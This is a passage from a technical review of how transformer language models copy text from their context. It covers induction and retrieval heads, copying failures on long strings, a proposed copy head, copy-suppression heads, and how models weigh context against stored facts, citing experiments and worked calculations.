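Shuffling the rows of GPT-2's query and key matrices, which disrupts its attention, raised the score for lists of related nouns from 3 to 90 per cent, and it no longer mattered whether the second list kept the original order. A transformer with random weights scored 100 per cent, so the ability to recall comes from training. The large difference between GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model suggests that this ability requires more varied data than Wikipedia provides. The Wikipedia model was also more sensitive to small changes in how the story introduced the list.

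For comparison, Armeni and colleagues tested an LSTM, a recurrent network with a fixed-size state. It recalled mainly the first few nouns of a list, and only when the intervening text was short. The order of the nouns didn't affect recall, but the LSTM recalled related nouns better. They conclude that the LSTM keeps a fading summary of the meaning, much like the early translation system that kept the topic of health but omitted the hospital.

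Differences in training data could still explain most of the contrast between GPT-2 and the LSTM. Comparing the LSTM with the weaker transformer is better because both learned from the same Wikipedia articles. That transformer recalled little, but it gave a lower surprisal to the original order, which the LSTM did not.

### Retrieval over long distances

Looking up one detail in a long document takes the same steps as continuing a repeated phrase. In the phone-book test, for example, the model has to find the person's name and copy the number that follows. Researchers call the heads that do this in long texts retrieval heads. These include the few heads that Bick and colleagues, and Michalak and Abreu, found sufficient for retrieval. Since an induction head can solve this kind of task, retrieval heads and induction heads probably overlap a lot.

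Length makes retrieval harder because all positions compete for attention. Suppose the right position scores higher than each of the other $n-1$ positions by a margin $\Delta$. Its share of the attention is then

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}.$$

If the right position's score is higher than every other position's by a margin of 9, it gets 89 per cent of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 7.5 per cent in a text of 100,000. To get half of the attention in a text of $n$ tokens, it needs a margin of about $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. The required margin grows slowly with length, and a model can learn a larger one if its training includes long texts, but short texts alone provide little training signal for it.

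### Where copying breaks down

Transformers can fail to copy a string exactly even when it is much shorter than their context window. Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of at most 50 tokens. Each example consisted of a string, a separator and the string again. Training ended when a model copied strings of length 50 without error, or after 10,000 steps. The researchers then tested the models on longer strings that still fitted into the context window. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent for short strings and dropped abruptly beyond a length that differed from model to model.

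They see this as a sign that every transformer can produce only a limited set of texts, however long its prompt. But the limit they derive for prompts of any length is far too high to explain failures within an ordinary context window, and they leave testing it empirically to future work.

Their tighter limit, for prompts of a given length, doesn't explain the drop either. It allows Llama-3.2-1B about 1,974 output tokens for every vector in the prompt, and a copying prompt contains a vector for each token of the string. Kuratov and colleagues also got the same model to reproduce 316 tokens of random words from one optimised memory vector, so it can write long strings that it couldn't have predicted. Further training on copying may change which strings the model can write, but is unlikely to remove most of them. If a model can write a string but fails to copy it, the problem must lie in how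 it uses the prompt.

Their alternative assumption is that a model's output doesn't change when a small enough share of its input tokens, say one in $p$, is deleted or duplicated. This already implies that copying fails. Once the prompt has at least $p$ tokens, the model would give the same output for a string and for the same string with one token missing, so at least one of the two copies would be wrong. The argument therefore can't explain why copying fails without independent evidence for the value of $p$ in real models.

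*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) makes a similar claim about long contexts. It proves that the number of input–output pairs a model can memorise through its prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and concludes that transformers have a memory limit independent of context length. It presents this as a formal justification for the decline in performance on long contexts. Again, proving that a limit exists doesn't show that models reach it at the lengths where they start to fail.

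More likely, the models learned a copying method that works only for lengths close to those in training. The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained on short strings also became less accurate on longer ones, although the same architecture could learn to copy strings of 300 letters.

An induction head that matches a fixed number of tokens could produce this pattern. A random string of 50 letters has about a 6 per cent chance of repeating a three-letter sequence. A head that matches the last three letters will nearly always find a unique match, so training gives it little reason to match more. In a string of 200 letters, the chance of a repeat is 67 per cent, and the same head will often find two matches with different continuations. This problem is much smaller for strings drawn from a large vocabulary, where repeats are rare.

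Position information may also contribute. If a model has learned to copy partly by position and its training strings ended at position 50, it has never had to copy from position 80. According to Meyer and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved under idealised assumptions that transformers can't copy strings of arbitrary length if they encode positions as absolute numbers.

The abruptness of the drop isn't strong evidence for a capacity limit, because a single wrong token makes the whole copy count as a failure. Suppose a model copies the first 50 tokens almost perfectly and gets each later token right 95 per cent of the time. It would copy 36 per cent of 70-token strings exactly, but only 8 per cent of 100-token strings. The share of correct tokens would decline only slightly.

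Training the same models on strings of up to 100 or 200 tokens would help decide between the explanations. If the drop moved to longer strings, a fixed capacity couldn't be the cause.

Finite precision can still cause failures with certain inputs. In *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), Barbero and colleagues found that transformers have trouble copying long sequences. Meyer and colleagues point out that these tests used highly artificial inputs, such as sequences that differ in only a few tokens or alternate between two symbols. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ positions, replacing one token changes the head's output by only about $1/n$ of the difference between the old and new tokens' values. In bf16, a 16-bit format often used in training, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so rounding can erase the change if the input is long enough.

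An induction head avoids this averaging if it can concentrate its attention on one position. It can't do this in a sequence of identical or alternating symbols, because a large share of the earlier positions match equally well. Random strings have far fewer such matches, so the loss of small differences is a better explanation for the failures that Barbero and colleagues found than for those in the copying test by Meyer and colleagues.

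## Why training favours copying

Language models learn to copy even though training only lowers their cross-entropy on the next token. Copying heads must therefore form because they help lower it. The most obvious reason they help is that text repeats itself. But some evidence suggests that copying is harder for transformers to learn than one might expect.

### How often text repeats itself

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the educational web pages that Badger also used, occur earlier in their 4,000-token context.

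This is weaker evidence for copying than it seems. Common tokens such as "the" and the comma turn up in almost any long passage, and a model can predict them from grammar alone. Suppose we drew every token at random, independently of the others. A token $v$ with frequency $f_v$ would then occur at least once among $n$ earlier tokens with probability $1-(1-f_v)^n$, so the share of repeated tokens would be

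$$\sum_v f_v\left[1-(1-f_v)^n\right].$$

With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the size Godey and Artzi use, and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, this comes to about 62 per cent after 4,096 tokens and averages about 53 per cent over all positions in a text of that length. Real frequencies don't follow the law exactly, but random text would clearly repeat itself almost as much as FineWeb-Edu does.

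*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses a stricter count, which includes only tokens that a model could predict correctly by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. In a training set of 41.7 billion tokens, 13.2 billion (31.7 per cent) qualified. The paper leaves these tokens out of the training loss, which reduces the pressure to copy. Even this count must include many tokens from stock phrases that a model could complete without the earlier example.

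*Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (Church, 2000) gives better evidence that words cluster. Church split Associated Press news articles in half and checked how often a word from the first half appeared again in the second. Of the 1,143 articles from 1990 that had "hostages" in the first half, 638 (56 per cent) also had it in the second, compared with only 1.5 per cent of all articles.

| Word, 1990 articles | Chance of appearing in the second half | Chance if it appeared in the first half | Ratio |
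|---|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.06% | 90% | 1,500 |
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% | 90 |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% | 37 |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 23 |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3 |
| John | 6.8% | 18% | 3 |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but "Kennedy" is far more likely to appear again in an article that has already used it. Church found that a word's frequency generally has a strong effect on whether an article mentions it, but hardly affects whether the article mentions it again.

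Some of this clustering comes from the topic. An article about Panama is likely to mention Noriega in both halves, and a model could predict that from a summary of the topic. Church also looked at words that were missing from the first half of an article but occurred in similar articles. These words were more likely than usual to appear in the second half, but less likely than words the first half had already used, so knowing the exact words helps more than knowing the topic.

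Church's figures don't show where in the second half a word will return. "Noriega" may have a 71 per cent chance of appearing somewhere in the next few hundred words and still be unlikely at any particular position. To benefit from the repetition, a model needs a cue that the word is about to appear, and an induction head uses the preceding token as that cue.

### What a copied token saves

Copying saves the most bits on rare words. If a surname makes up one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, a model that predicts from frequency alone needs $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits to specify it. If the model finds an earlier mention after the same title and gives the name a probability of one half, it needs only 1 bit, which saves 15.6 bits. For a word that makes up 5 per cent of all tokens, the same step saves only 3.3 bits, because the model needs just 4.3 bits to begin with.

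Copying also has a cost when the name doesn't follow. If the model puts half of the probability on the name, every other token gets about half of its previous probability and costs one more bit. Let $b$ be the name's usual frequency and $r$ its true probability after the cue. A model that changes its prediction from $b$ to $r$ saves an average of

$$r\log_2\frac{r}{b} + (1-r)\log_2\frac{1-r}{1-b}$$

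bits. For the surname, this is 7.3 bits if $r$ is one half, and still 0.085 bits if $r$ is only 1 in 100. The expression is never negative. Copying therefore pays whenever an earlier mention changes the odds, as long as the model gives the copied token a realistic probability.

The training of real models fits this account. In the Harry Potter passage that Olsson and colleagues examined, most of the changes in loss after induction heads formed were on tokens that occur several times. They chose this passage for fun, but the improvement also appears in the average loss over all training text, as a bump in a curve that otherwise falls smoothly. Most new abilities, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to be visible in that curve.

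None of this proves that a model copied any particular token. A model may predict "Obama" after "Barack" even if the name has not appeared earlier in the context. To test whether the model copied it, researchers have to remove the earlier mention or disable the heads that could attend to it, as Feucht and colleagues did.

### Why storing the text gains little

Repetition explains why earlier text is useful, but a model could also use that text by storing it in its current hidden vector. Badger argues that training doesn't produce such vectors because next-token prediction maps a long sequence to a single token. Many sequences lead to the same token, and many-to-one functions usually can't be inverted, so the task doesn't guarantee that the intermediate vectors preserve the input. Each prediction normally needs only a few earlier tokens, and the model can access all of them.

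The small gain from context supports this. At 3 to 4 bits each, the 450 tokens between the 50th and the 500th contain roughly 1,350 to 1,800 bits, but in the models of Olsson and colleagues they reduced the loss on the next token by only about 0.6 bits. A prediction therefore uses only a very small part of the information in those tokens.

But the many-to-one argument only shows that the task doesn't require a model to store its input. A model can pass all of its input through an intermediate vector and still output a single token. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different last vectors. Badger also points out that a model has no way to determine in advance which earlier tokens it will need. That would be a reason to store as much as possible if attention didn't keep the original text available.

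Badger presents the argument as theory. His experiments measure what vectors contain after different kinds of training, and don't directly test why models copy. But one experiment helps separate the effects of the training goal and attention. His memory models can read earlier chunks only through memory vectors, yet after next-token training these vectors didn't contain substantially more of the text than the vectors of ordinary models. The training goal therefore seems to produce poor storage even when the model can't look up the text.

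Lindqvist and Orvieto's DeltaNet model, which also lacks ordinary attention, provides similar evidence, since it copied far more text after training on copying than before. However, a model may also fail to store text because storage is hard to learn, not because it has little to gain. Badger's decoder suggests that this difficulty is real, as it ignored information-rich vectors until he changed the order of its training.

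### When copying appears in training

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form quite suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. For a large model, this is within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. In the same period, the gain from context rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stays there.

A likely reason for the delay is that the previous-token head and the induction head are of little use for copying without each other. An experiment by Olsson and colleagues supports this. They used mixed keys, which made the previous-token head unnecessary, and the gain from context appeared earlier in training in models with two or more layers.

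Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, report a much later change. They trained transformers with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens and regularly tested how well they copied random text. Each prompt contained 50 random sequences of about 18 tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to produce the next six. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and then rose sharply at 15 billion.

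Lv and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to solve new examples long after it has learned its training examples. Two standard methods for preventing overfitting, which also encourage grokking, improved copying too. Randomly dropping 10 per cent of the attention weights during training brought the rise in copying accuracy forward from 15 to 10 billion tokens. Weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, improved the final accuracy.

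The models could probably copy well enough for ordinary text long before they could pick out one of 50 meaningless sequences and continue it without an error. Their gain from context, measured by Olsson and colleagues' method, had already levelled off at 0.5 nats after about 1.85 billion tokens. The all-or-nothing scoring also makes the late rise look more abrupt, as in the copying test by Meyer and colleagues.

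The number of training tokens is also a poor way to compare the two studies. Lv and colleagues repeated their training with half and with twice as many sequences per update. All three models learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although by then the model with the largest batches had trained on four times as much text as the one with the smallest. A higher learning rate made copying appear sooner. Building the circuit therefore seems to depend more on how often and how far the weights move than on the amount of training text. However, Lv and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed when they changed the batch size. Many developers raise it for larger batches, which might reduce the difference in how much text the models need before they copy.

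A model can also start relying less on its context later in training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies transformers that first learn to take answers from examples in the prompt and later switch to a strategy that relies partly on their weights. The two strategies compete but, according to the paper, also help each other develop. The in-context strategy appears first because it is faster to learn. It lasted when the researchers changed the data so that the examples in the prompt matched the item the model was asked about.

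Such matches resemble the clustering Church measured, where the same name recurs within one article. If the result carries over to language models, they may need repetition in the training text both to start copying and to keep doing it. But the paper studies a simplified task, and ordinary text contains such repetition throughout.

### The output layer as an obstacle

To copy a token, the model must find it in the context and then give it a high score, using the same output layer as for every other prediction. Godey and Artzi argue that this layer makes copying unnecessarily hard to learn.

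In training, each prediction produces a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the score of every token in the vocabulary should change. Backpropagation passes this gradient through the output matrix $W$ to the hidden vector:

$$g_h = W^\top g_z,$$

where $g_z$ has one number for each token in the vocabulary and $g_h$ has one for each number in the hidden vector. In the smallest model that Godey and Artzi trained, this reduces 49,152 numbers to 576. A random gradient would keep about $576/49{,}152$, or 1.2 per cent, of its squared length.

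*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), an earlier paper by Godey and Artzi, reports that this step loses 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient's norm. They call this a gradient bottleneck and think it slows the training of all the layers below. It would also impair copying, since the layers that find the right token learn from the same reduced signal.

### A separate copy head

To give models another way to copy, Godey and Artzi add a copy head next to the output layer. It works like a single attention head, except that it turns its attention weights directly into probabilities for tokens. If it puts 90 per cent of its attention on an earlier "Ortega", it gives "Ortega" a probability of 90 per cent. The complete prediction for a token $v$ is

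$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\sum_{\tau\le t:\;x_\tau=v}\alpha_t(\tau), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t(1-s_t).$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction and $\alpha_t(\tau)$ is the attention on position $\tau$. The weight $\lambda_t$ determines how much the copy head counts. It depends on $c_t$, the probability the output layer gives to an extra "copy" entry in the vocabulary, and on $s_t$, the share of attention the copy head puts on an extra key that represents having nothing to copy.

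For example, let $c_t$ be 0.5 and $s_t$ be 0.2, so $\lambda_t$ is 0.4. Even if the ordinary prediction gives "Ortega" a probability of only 1 in 100,000, the combined probability is still about $0.4\times0.9 = 0.36$, a loss of 1.5 bits. The model learns when to copy and what to copy only by being trained to predict the next token.

Godey and Artzi trained models with and without the copy head, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. With full attention, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a copy head reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster. The speedup was the same for a hybrid in which only some layers attend to the whole context, and twofold for a model whose layers attend only to the last 256 tokens. Part of the twofold speedup must come from the copy head's access to older text, so the full-attention result is better evidence that copying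 itself is hard to learn.

For the smallest model with full attention, the copy head reduced perplexity from 16.33 to 15.83, which lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats per token. This improvement is small, but loss falls so slowly late in training that achieving it otherwise would take a lot of extra training. The gain was consistent across three training runs, and the copy head makes training the 1.7-billion-parameter model only about 3 per cent slower. On seven common language tests, the largest models improved by an average of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, though a few individual scores fell.

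Copying helped more when the text was less like the models' training data. The smallest model was trained only on English pages. The copy head lowered its perplexity by about 2 per cent on other English web text, 14 per cent on Arabic and 22 per cent on Chinese.

Models with a copy head also develop fewer induction heads. Godey and Artzi gave the 1.7-billion-parameter models a random sequence twice and counted the heads that put more than 30 per cent of their attention on the right token. When the two copies totalled 128 tokens, they found 4 such heads in the models with a copy head and 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. The copy head seems to do some of the copying that induction heads would otherwise do.

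In the same experiment, the ordinary model with full attention failed on longer sequences. When it was given a random sequence of 1,024 tokens twice in a row, its cross-entropy on the second copy was 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess, even though the whole text was only half as long as the texts it had trained on. Training on ordinary text thus doesn't reliably teach a transformer to copy arbitrary text, even within its usual context. With a copy head, the same model predicted the second copy almost perfectly.

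### Whether the lost gradient is to blame

The copy head also improved predictions of tokens that the model didn't copy. Godey and Artzi grouped tokens by the probability of the "copy" entry, and the copy head lowered the cross-entropy in every group, including the one where this probability was close to zero. They conclude that the additional gradient trains the rest of the network better. The improvement might instead come from attention heads that are no longer needed for copying and can do other work, but the 1.7-billion-parameter models differ by only about ten induction heads, out of 768 attention heads in each.

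They ran two further experiments to test their explanation, each with the smallest model and a single training run. In the first, they kept the copy head but stopped its gradient from reaching the rest of the network. The improvement over an ordinary model fell by about three quarters, from 0.031 to 0.008 nats per token. The model also used the copy head much less.

This shows that the network has to adapt to the copy head, but not that the output layer had been losing useful information. The copy head needs vectors that make positions easy to match. Without its own gradient to shape them, it has to use vectors the network developed for another purpose, so it would probably work less well even if the output layer lost nothing.

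In the second experiment, the models read individual bytes instead of tokens. There are only 257 possible outputs, fewer than the 576 numbers in the hidden vector, so the output layer can pass back the whole gradient. The copy head brought no improvement, as the explanation predicts. However, switching to bytes changed more than the output layer. The models still read 2,048 units at a time, but 2,048 bytes is only about 500 tokens of text, so they had less to copy from. Predicting the next letter of a word is also easier than predicting a whole name.

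In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) accepts that the output layer removes most of the gradient but doubts that this does any harm. The part that doesn't reach the hidden vector describes score changes that no change to this vector could produce with $W$ fixed, but it still trains $W$. When Murugan removed this part from the update to $W$ in a small model, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

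Murugan also examined an experiment from *Lost in Backpropagation* in which models trained worse when their output matrix had a lower rank, meaning fewer independent directions. Such a matrix restricts both the gradient and the predictions the model can make. To separate these effects, Murugan kept the ordinary predictions and reduced only the rank of the gradient. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the rank of the gradient raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the output matrix raised it by 0.18, so most of the damage came from the restricted predictions.

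This model has the same ratio of vocabulary size to vector length, 85 to 1, as Godey and Artzi's smallest model. But it is about 60 times smaller and was trained on only 1.23 million tokens, so the result may not hold for larger models. The experiment removes gradient that normally reaches the network, so it can't show whether additional gradient would help. Murugan tried several ways of sending the missing part of the gradient to the network, and none reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The copy head did better, but it also gives the model a new way to make predictions.

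The simplest demonstration of the bottleneck uses an artificial language called SpamLang, in which every text repeats a single symbol. Ordinary models with 135 million parameters predict only 34 per cent of tokens correctly when the vocabulary has 512,000 symbols. Models with a copy head solve the task at every vocabulary size tested. Murugan objects that a larger vocabulary also means fewer texts per symbol. In the largest setting of the original experiment, each symbol appeared in only about five texts of 64 tokens.

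To test this, Murugan trained a very simple model to map each symbol to another. It got everything right with 128 one-token texts per symbol, but its accuracy was 27 per cent with two 64-token texts per symbol, which contain the same number of tokens. Ordinary models may therefore fail at SpamLang because they see too few separate examples of each symbol. This would also explain why the copy head helps, without assuming that gradient is lost, since the copy head only has to learn which position to copy from, while the output layer has to learn how to produce each symbol.

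## Copying against stored knowledge, and repetition loops

When a model has to continue a random string or look up a number in an invented phone book, only the context contains the answer. But the model can also recall some facts, such as the capital of Poland, from its weights. To find out which source influences the model more, researchers write prompts that contradict what it learned in training.

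### A false capital

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested this with countries and their capitals. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked what the capital of Poland is. They counted "London" as the answer from the context and "Warsaw" as the stored answer. They created 62,992 prompts by pairing the countries with wrong capitals.

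Pythia-1.4B gave the stored answer 43 per cent of the time and the answer from the context 26 per cent of the time. The remaining 31 per cent of answers presumably named neither city. The model gave the real capital more often for countries that appear more often in the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. It was also less likely to copy a false capital with a common name, like Beijing, than one with a rare name, like Palikir. This may be because an earlier mention is much stronger evidence that a word will appear again if the word is rare. The model also knows more about Beijing that conflicts with the false statement.

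Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave stored answers more often. The increase appeared first for the countries mentioned most often, then for those mentioned less often.

Yu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They measured how much each head favours one answer over the other:

$$\Delta_h = o_h\cdot(w_{\text{Warsaw}} - w_{\text{London}}),$$

where $o_h$ is what head $h$ adds to the last hidden vector and each $w$ is a token's row in the output matrix. One head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B strongly favoured stored answers. When they multiplied its values by −0.7, the model gave the answer from the context 86 per cent of the time and the stored answer only 4 per cent of the time. A negative factor reverses what the head contributes, so this is a stronger intervention than switching the head off. Strengthening the head raised stored answers only from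 43 to 50 per cent.

The head mainly promotes geographical words. The same intervention on questions about other subjects made both kinds of answer rarer, so the head isn't a general switch between context and stored knowledge.

### Heads that suppress copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat it up to the last word, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, gave a higher probability to the true answer (here "Apple") than to the false one in only 4 per cent of 10,000 such prompts. Pythia-6.9B did so in 30 per cent.

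Two heads in GPT-2 small provided about 70 per cent of the heads' total support for the true answer over the false one. They did this mainly by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, rather than by attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the true answer scored higher than the false one in 50 per cent of cases. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B also raised the figure to 50 per cent.

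*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already studied one of these heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text. According to the paper, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. L10H7 turns this prediction into a query, which matches the key at the earlier "love". The head then lowers the score of "love", so "war" becomes more likely. L10H7 searches for the token that the model is about to predict, rather than for the current token as an induction head does.

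The head's weights support this account. For 96 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, a query made from the prediction of that token matches the token's own key better than any other key. For 85 per cent, the token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most when it attends to that token.

To find out how much of the head's work this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's direct effect entirely:

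$$1-\frac{D_{\text{only suppression left}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}} = 0.769.$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for about 77 per cent of the head's effect.

Suppression lowers the model's average loss because it corrects predictions in which earlier layers copied too confidently. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces a separate head for this, and they don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

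Because of copy suppression, experiments that switch off a copying head can make it look less important than it is. When the copying head no longer promotes a token, L10H7 has nothing to suppress, which partly makes up for the missing head. In one task, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of this compensation.

### Repeating a sentence or answering a question

A model that answers "Google" after "Redefine" might simply be following an instruction. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tested this by changing the first word. They also found that GPT-2 small had stored the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts in the original data, so they kept only the prompts for which the model had stored the fact and gave either the true answer or the false one.

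| Prompt for GPT-2 small | True answers |
|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% |
| "Assess" | 6.4% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% |
| "Verify" | 4.3% |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% |
| "Review" | 1.9% |
| "Redefine", followed by a question | 49.8% |

GPT-2 copied the statement almost every time even with "Fact Check" or "Verify", which should make a reader doubt it, so following instructions can't explain the result. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" had a far greater effect. The question removes the words "was developed by" from just before the answer, so an induction head loses the match it needs with the earlier statement. The comparison isn't exact because the question prompts partly cover different facts.

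This probably also explains some of the difference between the two original experiments. Yu and colleagues asked a question after the false statement, and Pythia-1.4B gave the stored answer more often than the false one. Ortu and colleagues repeated the statement, and even the larger Pythia-6.9B usually copied the false answer.

When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two suppressing heads in the question prompts, false answers nearly disappeared. But true answers rose only from about 50 to 64 per cent of all prompts, because many prompts now produced neither answer. Other parts of the model have to supply the right answer after the heads remove the copied one.

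The intervention also worked less well outside the original data. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many product names, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the true answer. Stored answers became the majority in only three subject areas, all related to vehicles, computers or the internet.

Llama-3.1-8B gave true answers to only 15 per cent of the repeated-sentence prompts, fewer than the somewhat smaller Pythia-6.9B. Each model had its own selection of prompts, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that size alone makes a model resist copying. Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads that controlled the outcome in Llama, and their best interventions raised true answers to 22 per cent. Control may be spread over more heads, or their method may have missed the important ones.

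### Following the context on request

A model is sometimes right to repeat a false statement from its context, such as when a user asks what a novel or an opinion article claims. To study how models choose between the context and their stored knowledge, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) added instructions such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. A model passed only if it gave the right answer under both instructions.

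They trained the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained further to follow requests, on this task, and it passed 95 per cent of the time. They then swapped the outputs of attention layers between pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. Swapping layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to switch the answer, although the model didn't retrieve the answer from the context until about layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

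Minder and colleagues looked for this choice in the hidden vector after layer 16. They searched for a single direction $u$, of length 1, such that exchanging the vector's component along $u$ between two prompts also exchanged the answers. They could then remove the instruction from the prompt and set the component by hand:

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u + c\,u,$$

with $c=6$ for the context and $c=-6$ for stored knowledge. The model gave the right answer for both settings in 83 per cent of cases. The same direction worked in the instruct model without the extra training, where it succeeded in 73 per cent of cases and did much better than written instructions. In the base model, which has had no training on instructions, it failed completely unless the prompt included examples of the task. Minder and colleagues also found such a direction in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, two open models from Google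 and Mistral.

Choosing between two sources takes only one bit, which a hidden vector can easily hold while attention supplies the answer. But the search was designed to find a direction that switches the answer, so its success doesn't prove that models use that direction when a prompt contains no instruction.

The models were also better at repeating a false answer stated in the context than at reasoning from a false premise. For example, if the context says that 5 equals 9, the model should answer that (5 + 1)/2 is 5. Good scores on simple conflicts may therefore partly reflect copying, even when the prompt asks the model to follow the context.

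### Contextual entrainment

A word can become more likely just because it appears in the context, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a short text in front of a question and measured the probability that the model would answer with a word from that text. The text could be a statement about a similar subject, an unrelated statement, or a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about what colour mangoes are on the inside.

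Even "Promotion" became a more likely answer. Words like this typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and could become 10 to 100 times more likely after appearing in the context. The effect occurred in GPT-2 XL and in four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. Unlike ordinary induction, it doesn't require the words before the copied token to appear again.

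This adjustment would be sensible in most texts, since words tend to recur, as Church found in news articles. A model that has learned this pattern should raise the probability of almost any unusual word it has just read. Doing so becomes a problem when the word competes with the answer to a question.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, even when they were about another subject. The context could also help the model answer correctly. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence about the language of Russia, "Spanish" became one of its top answers.

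To find the heads involved, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on–off switch. They trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capitals, this turned off 36 heads. On new prompts with all heads on, an unrelated capital mentioned in the context ranked 38th on average among all possible next tokens. With the 36 heads off, it fell to about 1,290th, compared with 1,757th when the context didn't mention it. Performance on other tasks fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

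Other kinds of question produced different sets of 30 to 110 heads. The training also rewarded a higher score for the correct answer, so some of the selected heads may do more than raise the scores of words from the context. With the 36 heads turned off, the correct answer's lead was even larger than in the original model without any distracting context.

### When the context lowers accuracy

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to whole sentences and to 26 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They also measured how often the models' freely written answers were correct. For example, they stated either that Paris is part of France or that Tokyo is part of France, then asked which country Tokyo is in.

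| Model | No statement | True statement about another subject | False statement about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

The false statement can lower accuracy because the model may copy without regard to the question, or because it may reasonably accept what the prompt says about Tokyo. A true statement about Paris gives no reason to change the answer, so it is a better test of unwanted copying. It lowered the accuracy of all three base models, while the instruct models lost at most about 7 points. Some of the base models' loss may have another cause, such as writing more statements instead of answering the question.

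Liu and Chu found that 2 to 4 per cent of heads contributed to entrainment across many kinds of question. Switching them off roughly halved entrainment. But average accuracy after a true statement about another subject rose only from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent, still far below the 77.5 per cent without a statement. Either the remaining entrainment causes most of the lost accuracy, or the statement also lowers accuracy in other ways.

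How model size affects entrainment depends on the context. For opinion statements, entrainment in Qwen3 models fell from 3.91 per token at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. If these are natural logarithms, each token of the repeated sentence became about 50 times more likely in the small model and 28 times more likely in the large one. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that entrainment falls with size for related and false statements but rises for irrelevant statements and random words, in two model families with up to 13 billion parameters. Liu and Chu, however, found that it rises slightly with size for false statements. The two studies may define false statements differently, since Liu and Chu's contradict the fact that the question asks for.

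Evidence about the effect covers models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the experiments on individual heads and directions used models with at most 9 billion. The same few heads may not control copying in much larger models, given Dotsinski and colleagues' difficulty with Llama.

### How a repetition loop builds up

Copying can also reinforce itself, because a model's own output becomes part of its context. Suppose a model starts a sentence the same way as an earlier one. Induction heads attend to the earlier sentence and raise the probability of its next token. If the model writes that token, the match becomes longer, and the following token becomes easier to copy. By the end of the sentence, the context contains two copies in a row. Since the first copy was followed by the same sentence again, copying now favours a third.

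More copies also attract more attention. If $k$ earlier positions match equally well and each scores higher than the other positions by a margin $\Delta$, their combined share of a head's attention is

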